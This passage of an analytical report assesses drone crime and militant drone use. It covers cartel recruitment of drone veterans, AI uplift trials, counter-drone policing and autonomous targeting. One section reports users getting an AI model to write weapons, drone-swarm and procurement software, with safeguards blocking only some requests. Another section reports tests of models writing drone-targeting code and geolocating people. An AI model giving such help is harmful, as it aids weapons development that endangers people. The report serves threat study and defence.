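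Cartels also hire people who already have military training. Colombia retires roughly 10,000 service members a year, many in their early forties with small pensions, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a long-established trade in their labour that has taken Colombians to Yemen and Sudan. In June 2025 Mexico arrested 12 Colombians in Michoacán after a mine killed eight Mexican soldiers. Nine of the 12 were former soldiers, according to SOFX's *Ex-Colombian Soldiers Are Joining Mexican Drug Cartels, Says Security Chief* (2025). One instructor can train many others. A recruit told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he had given weapons training to about 100 cartel fighters, many of them under 18 and there against their will. However, the newspaper reported mainly on expertise in explosives, which no consumer product supplies.

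The war in Ukraine has since given more people the other scarce skill. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that Mexican cartels were recruiting Colombians who had flown drones there (Ocaño, *Cárteles reclutan a colombianos excombatientes en Ucrania expertos en drones*, 2026). The Post's sources, a US official and other people with direct knowledge, described both large payments and coercion (Unomásuno, *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania*, 2026). Colombian criminals and guerrillas apparently also try to place fighters at the front so that they can bring the methods home (Ynet, *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones*, 2026). Ukraine screens its foreign volunteers, but an alleged member of the Brazilian gang Red Command got through (Forces News, *Foreign volunteers who fought for Ukraine being courted*).

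These reports don't give the number of pilots, so they are better evidence of what cartels want than of what they have. Cartels have clearly acquired some of the skill, whatever the route. Stefano Ritondale of Artorias, an intelligence firm that tracks cartels, told The War Zone that the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels were using FPV drones against each other.

Occasionally a government supplies the experts. The Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. Ukrainian intelligence had sent it about 20 experienced drone operators and about 150 FPV drones, according to *Syrian rebels had help from Ukraine in humiliating Russia*, a Washington Post column by Ignatius based on unnamed sources. Ukraine had earlier "categorically" rejected a similar Russian accusation, Reuters reported.

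If the account is right, Ukraine's help arrived two or three weeks before the offensive began. It included few drones, fewer than Ukraine would buy in 20 minutes at the rate it planned to buy FPV drones in 2025. HTS had been producing its own drones since 2019. *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (McDonald, 2024) describes a military academy that trained successive groups of specialists, pilots who practised on simulators and then in the field, and small workshops that tested each aircraft before sending it to the front. Western intelligence sources thought the Ukrainian aid played only a modest part in Assad's fall, according to Russia Matters' *Ukraine Helped Syrian Rebels Deliver Blow to Russia* (2024).

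Twenty instructors may still have helped HTS, because it had pilots for them to advise and a supply of drones. A group with neither would probably have used up the 150 drones and been left with no lasting benefit.

### Why lone offenders mostly did not follow

If using armed drones took four skills, and one adult in ten had each of them independently of the others, only one adult in 10,000 would have all four. A group of 30 would have about an 84% chance of having all four among its members. Real skills tend to occur together, since hobbyists who fly drones can often repair them too, so a lone offender's odds are better than in this example. He is still at a large disadvantage, and he has nobody to teach him the skills he lacks.

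Organisations also spread training over many attacks. If a pilot needs 100 hours of practice, a unit that flies 200 attacks averages half an hour of practice per attack, whereas a man planning one attack needs the full 100 hours for it. A cartel that crashes a drone can try again the next day, but a lone attacker may be in custody after his first attempt.

Skill is only part of the explanation, since many hobbyists already fly well and almost none of them attack anyone. A lone offender also tends to have a single unguarded target, for which a gun or a car works better, while groups that fight over territory repeatedly face guarded targets. So even an AI model that made flying and repair easy for everyone would probably matter more to groups short of experts than to individuals.

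### Whose work Claude did in six weapons cases

General AI models could in principle do some of the work an offender would otherwise need colleagues for. The best evidence of people trying this is six conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

| User | Whose work Claude did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cell in northern Yemen | Software engineers on rocket and missile programmes | A test firing that appears to have failed |
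| Freelance team in Russia | Programmers for an attack-drone swarm | Tests in simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| User probably linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Proposal writers and a critical reviewer, for an anti-torpedo system | A technical proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Chinese defence researcher | Developers of planning software for electronic warfare | Twelve versions of the software |
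| Self-described procurement manager in Moscow | A clerk who finds suppliers and drafts tenders | Purchases of goods with civilian and military uses, including one order described as shipped |
| Editor of Chinese intelligence briefings | Research assistants | Reports for senior officials, one of them 23 pages long |

All of this was desk work. Anthropic notes that the users developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware, and that Claude helped them build and refine the software. The Yemeni cell ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a job, such as coding, research or checking the code. Within hours of the failed test firing, its members went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Claude's answer may have been good, but they would have had to build and fire another rocket to find out.

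Anthropic found no evidence that the cell deployed a working weapon. The company's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

The procurement case is closer to what a smuggling group needs. The user had Claude search marketplaces for prices, find intermediaries in third countries and write to suppliers, work a clerk would otherwise have done. Each request looked like ordinary business, which Anthropic says makes such activity especially hard to catch. But paperwork is only one part of a supply chain. Myanmar's resistance, for example, ran short of batteries because of a closed border.

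None of the six users was an ordinary criminal group. The Russian freelancers were the closest, a small team that did both civilian and military work, and a cartel with money could presumably hire people like them. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight had done only ordinary freelance jobs. The team designed its swarm so that software could choose targets without a person, which is the top step of the ladder of autonomy. But tests on a computer and a workbench are weak evidence that the design would work outdoors.

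### Testing whether models can write drone software

Alongside these cases, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tests several models on similar work in simulation. Each model received a written brief and a small simulated quadcopter, in an environment with wind and imperfect sensors. It wrote flight software, launched the drone, received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight, and revised its code. It was limited to 12 to 15 launches, and conditions varied between launches so that it could not memorise a solution.

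In the main task, the software had to steer the drone to a vehicle the testers had already marked. The five models that attempted it were three of Anthropic's strongest at the time, its weaker Sonnet 5, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

| Simulated launches that reached the vehicle | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
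| Moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

A second task, releasing a simulated load over a mark, was much easier when the mark stood still, and even Kimi K3 then came within five metres on 83% of flights. In the hardest version, with a moving target and gusts of wind, Opus 5 did so on 28% of flights and no other model on more than 7%. In the third task, every model but Sonnet 5 could fly a route when satellite positioning worked, but almost all flights missed the destination when it did not.

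The models' scores drop steeply as the simulation becomes more realistic, so a person who relied on a model alone would probably end up with a drone that worked only in a demonstration. Anthropic reasonably argues that the scores are a lower bound, because the models had no internet access and no human partner to spot their mistakes. But the test flights were also free and instant, while a real group uses up an aircraft and a day's work on each one. The evaluation measured what models can do alone, not how much they help a person. Anthropic also expects shortages of materials to keep limiting many groups.

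The marginal advantage of using a model is smaller still, because a group can already buy this kind of software for a few hundred dollars, at least at Ukrainian prices, and having a model write a worse version from scratch saves very little. Models matter more to groups that sellers refuse to supply. For those groups, Kimi K3 is the model most worth monitoring, because its developer cannot ban someone who runs a private copy.

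Anthropic's evaluation also tested finding people, and the models did better at this. From outdoor photographs alone, Mythos Preview guessed the location with a median error of 37 km. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing places from street images, have a median error of 151 km, though on different pictures. In another test, at least one of six models placed 8% of 1,697 Twitter users within a kilometre of home, using only a week of their posts and a search tool. This work requires no physical skill, and it would help a stalker or kidnapper who never uses a drone. AI-assisted physical crime seems most likely to grow through this kind of search.

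### What happens when novices use AI on physical tasks

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight volunteers from its staff, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams. It gave each team a robot dog and a day to make it fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

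Most of the gain came from connecting a laptop to the robot dog and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. That team was faster at some later steps, including writing a program to steer the dog. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab it.

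Two teams on a single day are weak evidence, and these volunteers used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably hurt them more than it would hurt most people. The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), gave a newer model, Opus 4.7, most of the same tasks with no human help beyond plugging in the laptop, typing the first instruction and approving its actions. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, it took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

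The model still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and pushed, but with poor control, whereas people using the ordinary handset had learned to nudge the ball back with a little practice. The robot was capable of the task, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. Ten months of AI progress had nearly eliminated the work of getting a robot to respond to a computer, but had helped much less with controlling the ball, where each push depends on where the ball went after the last one.

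Laboratory work allows a larger test because researchers can recruit many novices and mark their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best chatbots of summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

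That difference is no evidence that chatbots hurt, and it is weak evidence that they don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also tended to get further through each procedure before getting stuck.

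Chatbots helped most with growing cells, which depends on careful handling, and people who had them succeeded about six days sooner. They helped least with working out which materials to use, because they were often wrong, though newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. These results don't fit a simple rule that AI helps with thinking but not with manual work. But participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that they needed to watch somebody do the work.

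The gain is much larger for tasks done entirely on a computer. In a trial of 57 novices described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and infers that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The ratios aren't exactly comparable, because 4.16 measures accuracy and 1.4 measures completed tasks. Still, the larger gain on digital tasks is consistent with *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), in which Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues regard skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for an untrained person.

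Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disagrees in part. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of testing, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Novices in Hong and colleagues' randomised trial also sometimes succeeded, with or without a model. A threat analyst needs to know how many more succeed because of the model, and for the models of mid-2025 the trial is the better guide to that.

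### Setting software gains against hands-on skill

If AI gave everyone the programming skill in the example of four skills, a lone offender's chance of having all four would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The group of 30 would gain far less in proportion, going from 84% to 88%. If 100,000 people each wanted to attack someone with a drone, the number able to do it alone would rise from 10 to 100, and the other 99,900 would still lack at least one of the skills. Nobody needs to write software to use a piloted drone, so programming help would make almost no difference there.

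Cartels' hiring also suggests that advice from AI doesn't replace practice. In September 2026 anyone could ask a capable model how to fly or repair a drone, yet cartels were reportedly paying large sums to hire veterans of the war in Ukraine and coercing others. The evidence isn't conclusive, because veterans also bring combat experience, and criminals may be slow to notice what models can do.

So far, products have reduced the need for skill more than advice has. A consumer drone balances its own rotors, so a beginner never has to learn how, and coaching could not have opened flying to so many people as quickly. General models may eventually have a similar effect by operating machines that already have the dexterity built in. This has begun in laboratories. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote and ran a working procedure on a liquid-handling robot. In *LabApprentice* (2026),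 Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robot and the instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments, did the bench work and judged every result.

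## Estimating the risk of detection and arrest

An offender who can afford a drone and fly it still has to consider arrest. The chance of arrest (q in the formula for the value of a method) tends to be higher for drone crime than for online fraud because drone crime leaves more evidence.

A shop or website may have a record of the drone's sale. If officers recover or capture the drone, they have its serial number and often a log of earlier flights. The pilot was within control range at the time. He also usually lives in the country where he committed the crime, so the same authorities can seize the drone, search his home and charge him. A fraudster leaves payment records and login addresses, but foreign companies often hold them.

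Police who spot a drone can now infer less about where its pilot is. The first Phantom could fly only 300 metres from its pilot, so officers who saw one over a prison had about 0.3 square kilometres to search. The Mavic 4 Pro's range of 32 kilometres increases that area to more than 3,200 square kilometres, though hills and buildings shorten the range in practice.

Remote identification rules are meant to restore that clue by requiring a drone to broadcast its identity, its position and its pilot's position to anyone nearby. The United States generally requires this, along with registration, for drones of 250 grams or more. EU rules have required remote identification on most new drones above that weight since 2024, and Britain started phasing it in at the beginning of 2026. Mexico requires owners to register drones above 250 grams, but CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* warns that such rules may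 be little more than political posturing without progress against organised crime.

A smuggler is unlikely to register a drone in his own name, so registration and identification rules help mainly by identifying everyone else. If nearly every hobbyist's drone broadcasts an identity, officers can phone the hobbyists and concentrate on the drone that broadcasts nothing.

### Catching pilots and catching fraudsters

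Some of the few official figures on how often police catch drone pilots come from the 2026 men's football World Cup. On match days, nobody could fly a drone within three nautical miles of a US stadium, up to 3,000 feet, without permission from air traffic controllers, according to Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026). The Kansas City figures below come from HSToday's *Eight Drones Seized and Two Violation Notices Issued* (2026) and Small Wars Journal's slightly later *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). The national figures are the FBI's, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026).

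| | Drones detected | Drones seized | Action against pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, early count | 19 | 8 (42%) | 2 violation notices |
| Kansas City, later count | 22 | 16 (73%) | At least 5 criminal citations |
| All 11 US host cities | Almost 1,600 | More than 700 (about 44%) | "Several" arrests, according to Reuters |

These percentages leave out drones that nobody detected, and most of the pilots were careless rather than criminal. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) describes hobbyists taking photographs as the most likely problem, and Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) reports charges against a Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston.

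In the early Kansas City count, officers seized all eight drones and their controllers, so they presumably reached the pilots, yet they gave out only two notices. They would have been very unlikely to let a pilot go after finding drugs or a weapon on his drone. The share of pilots who received notices therefore understates the risk to a smuggler whom police find.

No arrest rate for online fraud is directly comparable, because nobody knows how many offenders are behind the million complaints that the FBI received in 2025. Arrests per offence would also be misleading, because some offenders commit far more offences than others. Police broke up both the London prison-drone gang and the Latvian group that rented out phone numbers, each of which had seven members. The London gang had made over 50 drops, or about seven per member. The Latvians had helped their customers open 49 million online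 accounts, or seven million per member.

This is partly a matter of how risk accumulates. If a smuggler has a chance q of arrest on each flight, his chance of arrest within n flights is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a drone operator ran a 2% risk of arrest on each flight, an invented figure, his chance of being arrested at least once would reach 64% after 50 flights. A fraudster who ran the same 2% risk on each campaign of 100,000 messages would have to send five million messages to reach the same chance of arrest.

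### How defenders detect and stop a drone

Radar detects the aircraft, radio sensors pick up the signals between the drone and its controller, and cameras help an operator check that the object isn't a bird. CSIS reports that officials at the World Cup expected to have about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do about it.

| Method | What it does | Main limit in a city |
|---|---|---|
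| Jamming | Drowns out the link between pilot and drone | Can disrupt other users' signals, and the drone still comes down somewhere |
| Taking control | Uses the drone's own control link to land it in a chosen spot | Needs a radio link that the equipment can read |
| Interceptor with a net | Catches the drone and tows it away | Has to reach the drone in time |
| Laser | Damages the drone with a beam | Short range, and a danger to other aircraft |
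| Fixed net or grille | Blocks the way in | Protects only the place where it hangs |

Taking control of a drone is the gentlest way to stop it. DroneXL's *FBI Counter-Drone Force For World Cup 2026 Will Run Just 60 Officers* (2026) describes an FBI demonstration in which operators about a mile from a drone detected it, tracked it and seized control without firing a shot.

Radio sensors, jamming and taking control of a drone all depend on its radio link. Altman (2026), in *Alleged Plot On White House UFC Fight*, points out that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable don't have one. Defenders then have to find and stop the aircraft itself. A city that buys only radio equipment may miss these drones and conclude that none are flying. Fibre-optic drones are still rare even in Colombia, so the gap is small for now, but governments buy this equipment to last for years.

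Defence can also fail because of poor organisation. Before the World Cup, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned that different agencies' systems could interfere with one another and leave gaps, according to CSIS. The federal grant that paid for the host cities' equipment ends in September 2028 and covers no upkeep after that. Police equipment can end up with criminals, and CSIS warns that wider purchases would make this more likely. It describes a photograph of a member of one Sinaloa cartel faction carrying a jammer that retails for about $100,000.

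Washington's $250 million grant to the host states comes to roughly $357,000 for each of the 700 drones seized. If the same equipment served at ten more events of that size, the cost per drone seized would fall to about $32,000, still far more than the price of a consumer drone. These figures leave out wages and federal agencies' own equipment. The more relevant comparison is with the harm prevented. At $10 million a life, the grant would be worth its cost if it prevented one attack that would have killed 25 people, but nobody knows how likely such an attack was.

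CSIS argues that covering rural Mexico or Colombia with jammers would cost too much, disrupt civilian communications and interfere with air travel. Colombia's $25 million purchase of anti-drone systems was for military bases and does not cover the villages that armed groups bomb.

### Who may bring a drone down

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so interfering with one in flight is normally illegal. Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies were allowed to do so. According to CSIS, stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and DHS for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The SAFER SKIES Act then extended the power to state and local officers who complete federal training, but the detailed rules took effect only on 1 July 2026, nearly three weeks into the World Cup. Until then, 60 local officers who had taken a two-week FBI course worked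 as temporary federal officers, five or six to a city.

In Britain, a 2021 act lets police order a drone pilot to land. EU law covers registration and identification, but each member state decides who may jam or shoot down a drone. A prison, an airport and a city-centre concert can therefore face different rules within one country, and a defender who owns suitable equipment may not be legally allowed to use it.

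American officers can't arrest a drone pilot who is standing in Mexico. CSIS's *The United States Needs a Southwest Drone Wall* reports that agents near El Paso see unidentified drones watching them every day from just across the Rio Grande. The US Army has therefore tried to destroy the drones. On 25 and 26 August 2026 an Army laser brought down three that the military linked to cartels, according to the Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026). The US military estimated in 2024 that there were more than 1,000 drone incursions a month, which would be more than 60 over two days, though hobbyists probably flew many of those drones.

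Lasers have also caused problems for the people they are meant to protect. In February 2026 the authorities announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso and blamed cartel drones, but Small Wars Journal's *Drones and Border Cartels* (2026) reports that aviation officials were more worried about a new laser the military was testing. The closure lasted less than eight hours. The War Zone has also reported that a laser on the border shot down a small Border Patrol drone.

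Cooperation between Mexico and the United States would help more with arrests. The two countries ran a joint anti-drone operation around Tijuana and San Diego from 31 August to 21 September, according to Mexico News Daily's *US, Mexico carry out ‘High Eagle’ operation to ground cartel drones*. They have also signed a declaration on drones, but it is non-binding and has no agreed models, quantities, costs or delivery dates, according to Mexico News Daily's *In latest show of security cooperation, Mexico and US sign drone agreement*.

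### Drone plots in countries at peace

In June 2026 the FBI arrested members of a group who allegedly planned to attack a mixed-martial-arts event on the White House lawn. According to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*, they meant to set off explosive drones over the arena so that snipers could shoot officials as they fled. One message gave a price of $1,300 for "the drones and the charges". A grand jury later indicted eight men, who are all presumed innocent (Justice Department, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*, 2026).

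The drones were the least finished part of the alleged White House UFC plot. The plan called for 15 people, including five drone operators, but DroneXL's *DOJ charges five White House UFC drone plot* (2026) reports that the complaints describe one man who said he had a single drone and was working on more. Agents found rifles, handguns and thousands of rounds of ammunition. According to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*, another defendant had allegedly agreed to make drone parts. Altman found no public evidence that the group could have carried out the attack.

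One suspect's mother alerted the authorities four days before the event, according to The New York Times' *Five charged in alleged plot to attack White House with explosive-laden drones*. A detective interviewed him in hospital, and messages on his phone helped lead investigators to the others. No counter-drone system played a part in stopping them. Within a month, prosecutors had charged men from six states in one indictment, which would be very hard to do with a fraud ring spread over six countries.

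Four earlier cases help to put this one in context, though the list is not complete.

| Case | Target | How far it got | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2011 | The Pentagon and the US Capitol | The plotter had a model aircraft, and explosives from undercover agents | Arrest before the attack |
| Caracas, 2018 | Venezuela's president | Drones carrying explosives flew but did not kill him | The attack failed |
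| Pennsylvania, 2019 | A former girlfriend's house | The man dropped home-made bombs | Arrest afterwards, and five years in prison |
| Nashville, 2024 | An electricity substation | Prosecutors allege that the suspect was about to launch, with explosives from undercover agents | Arrest before the attack |
| Washington, 2026 | The White House event | One drone, by a suspect's own account | A mother's warning and an FBI investigation |

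Police stopped three of these plots, but policing is a less convincing explanation for why there are so few. If police were stopping many capable attackers, prosecutors should have announced many advanced plots, since they rarely keep quiet about such successes. In the Massachusetts and Nashville cases, undercover agents supplied the explosives, so those plots might never have got as far as they did without the police.

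A lack of explosives explains more. Two of the five plotters or groups got their explosives from the FBI, and the White House group apparently had no working armed drone. But the Pennsylvania man made his own bombs, and this does not explain why attackers who had explosives didn't use a drone. The bombers in Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 carried their bombs in by hand. They could have bought a consumer drone, but a small drone could not have lifted bombs of that size.

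The remaining explanation, that criminals have simpler alternatives, probably accounts for most of the scarcity. Even the White House group planned to kill with rifles it already had and to use drones mainly to frighten the crowd. The choice of targets also supports this explanation. Four of the five were people or places protected by guards or fences, like the compound in the earlier cost comparison, whereas most people who want to kill someone choose an easier target.

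This judgement rests on five cases and could easily change. If drone plots against unguarded targets became common, simpler alternatives would no longer explain the rest.

### Testing whether barriers make drones easy to defeat

English prisons offer modest support for the UCL delegates' view that barriers make attack drones easy to defeat. Netting is affordable there and drone incidents have fallen, although drug finds have not. President Trump is building a White House ballroom that Altman describes as a kind of defensive fortification, but like a prison net, it protects only the people underneath it.

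Most World Cup stadiums and fan festivals could not rely on barriers, because the crowds were in the open or under partly open roofs, so the organisers used flight bans, sensors and officers on the ground. The Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) credits them with seizing more than 700 drones before they could disrupt the tournament. But CSIS observed during the tournament that the system had so far faced only hobbyists. Police seized about 44% of the 1,600 drones. If they had seized attackers' drones at the same rate, an attacker would more likely than not have kept his. That may be too pessimistic, as some of the other 900 pilots probably landed or flew away once they knew about the ban.

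Stopping a drone may not be enough to protect a crowd either. The alleged White House plan relied on panic and did not need the drones to hit anyone. CSIS adds that when a drone is over a packed stadium, defenders have nowhere to intercept it away from people.

The delegates were right about enclosed sites but wrong about open crowds, so a single rating for both will mislead. In the invented scores used earlier to explain their formula, attack drones had 0 for achievability and −1 for defeatability, where a higher number means harder to stop. If an analyst raises defeatability to +1 for open crowds, the two scores add up to 1. The drones' final score is then also 1, because their harm and profit add up to 2. Phishing still ranks slightly higher, at 1.2, but attack drones would overtake it if they became a little easier to use.

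## Separating what autonomy adds from what remote control already gives

Software that took over part of the flying would make attack drones easier to use. Armies have tried this far more than criminals have, and most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Soldiers there use both ordinary piloted drones and drones with terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen.

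### What terminal guidance does to the hit rate

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, concludes that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Soldiers then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

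On average, a group needs 1 ÷ p drones for each success, where p is the chance that a single drone succeeds. The table uses the midpoint of each range Bondar reports, including the 30–50% success rate of highly skilled pilots without guidance. It assumes $500 for a basic FPV drone and $300 for guidance, and leaves out the cost of the crew and the weapon.

| | Success rate | Drones per success | Cost of aircraft per success |
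|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $1,070 |

Guidance cuts the cost by two thirds for a group with ordinary pilots, but by only about 15% for a group with excellent ones. The guidance itself can cost less than the figure used in the table, since one Ukrainian company told Bondar that its unit cost $50 to $100.

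The 70–80% figure comes from interviews, not a controlled trial, and some of the people who vouched for it work for companies in the industry. A drone also counted as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius", so one that disabled a tank without destroying it could qualify.

Guidance can only help a drone that gets close enough to lock on. If 75 of every 100 guided drones succeed, at most 25 are lost on the way. Pilots without guidance fail 85 times in 100, so if their drones get close as often, at least 60 of those failures happen near the target. Bondar's account of the battlefield makes this plausible, since jammers protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and vehicles move. A farming village that a cartel bombs presumably has no jammer, and houses don't move, so guidance would add less there than it does in Ukraine.

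Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to only about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That increase looks far too high, because if half of a fixed number of drones hit four times as often, total hits rise to only 2.5 times the original number.

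It is unclear whether Ukraine reached half, but guidance has spread. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use one company's guided drone. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes large-scale use since late 2025 of drones that have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on targets semi-autonomously. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), by the Kyiv think tank KSE Institute, describes AI in the sector as "still mainly human-in-the-loop", meaning that people still make most of the decisions.

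### Doing without a skilled pilot

Bondar found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice. This is the best evidence that autonomy reduces the skill needed, but it applies only to the part of the flight that the software takes over.

In a demonstration NPR watched in a field outside Kyiv, a pilot steered a drone by hand and locked it onto a car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software handles the last 500 metres, so a person would still fly 95% of a ten-kilometre flight.

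Autonomous guidance is worth almost nothing to prison smugglers, because a consumer camera drone already hovers by itself. The London gang's leader charged £600 per drop, less than 2% of the £37,700 that one package was worth inside, so a dealer would save little by replacing the pilot with software. Cartels that reportedly pay veterans of the war in Ukraine to fly for them have much more to gain, because guidance would let them use less skilled pilots.

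### Doing without a link to the operator

A drone that needs no radio link keeps flying when jammed, and its pilot does not have to stay within range. Terminal guidance removes the need for a link during the last stretch of flight, and Ukrainian soldiers rely on it in combat.

Long-range drones automate more of the flight by following a route stored on board. Bondar describes Ukrainian ones that pass more than 1,000 waypoints and find their way by comparing the ground below with stored images. But at the time of her study, a person still steered the best-known model, the Lyutyi, on its final approach. One operator said analysts gave him a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. Part of the pilot's work had moved to these analysts, and a small gang would have to do that work itself.

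Fibre-optic cables are another way to avoid jamming. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. They have no radio link to jam, but a person still flies them all the way. A cable adds about $200 to the cost of a drone, roughly as much as guidance does. The National Guard has access to some of the most advanced guidance in the world, yet it has solved much of its jamming problem with drones that rely more on pilots. An offender whose only difficulty was jamming could do the same, although a cable would not make up for poor piloting.

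### Several machines per person

In March 2025 Bondar found no true swarms in Ukraine, by which she meant drones that communicate, make decisions and adjust to one another. Ukrainian forces had run only small experiments. In December 2024 they had attacked near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines remotely.

Since then, claims about drone swarms have grown faster than the evidence. In November 2025 KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) listed "swarm intelligence" among the functions of drones that Ukraine now fields. The term could mean drones that divide targets among themselves, or several drones that are launched by one operator and each fly alone. Sweden announced a test of a system for up to 100 drones with the defence company Saab, according to SOFX's *Sweden to Test Advanced Drone Swarm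 Technology in March* (2025), but the announcement doesn't show whether the system works.

In June 2026, CSIS counted a crew of three to six for one FPV strike, including a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Guidance could reduce that labour by raising the success rate and by removing the pilot. If a crew of four flies one drone at a time with a 15% success rate, each success takes 6.7 attempts, or the work of about 27 people for one mission each. At 75%, it takes the work of about five, and removing the pilot as well lowers that to four. Most of the reduction comes from missing less often, which doesn't require a swarm.

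A cartel or guerrilla group can also launch many drones at once by using many pilots. The 15-drone attack in Colombia that the UN called a swarm had one command centre, but that describes how the group was organised and doesn't show that the drones coordinated themselves.

### Drones that chose their own targets

Three recent cases go beyond terminal guidance, because software reportedly chose what to hit.

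| | What people decided | What the software decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, around mid-2024 | When to switch ten drones to autonomous mode | Which Russian soldiers to attack | A drone developer's account |
| Swedish test range, January 2026 | The mission, its limits and the launch | Which of several objects was most valuable | A company trial |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 6 July 2026 | Which petrol station to attack | What to hit there, probably propane tanks | Wreckage, code and photographs |

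The account of the Chasiv Yar test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He has a commercial interest in autonomous weapons, and the story took two years to surface. But Ukraine's former defence minister has since told The New York Times that the country tested a fully autonomous system, which makes the account more plausible without confirming the details.

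In Sweden, a small drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped explosives on it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the software relied on a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene. The trial showed that a small drone can find, choose and strike a target without a pilot intervening, but it is weak evidence that one could do so on a city street, because people had limited what could go wrong on the range.

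The Zaporizhzhia case has the best physical evidence. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where it hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two others. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer but no antennas in the wreckage, and they could read code listing the kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its consumer products.

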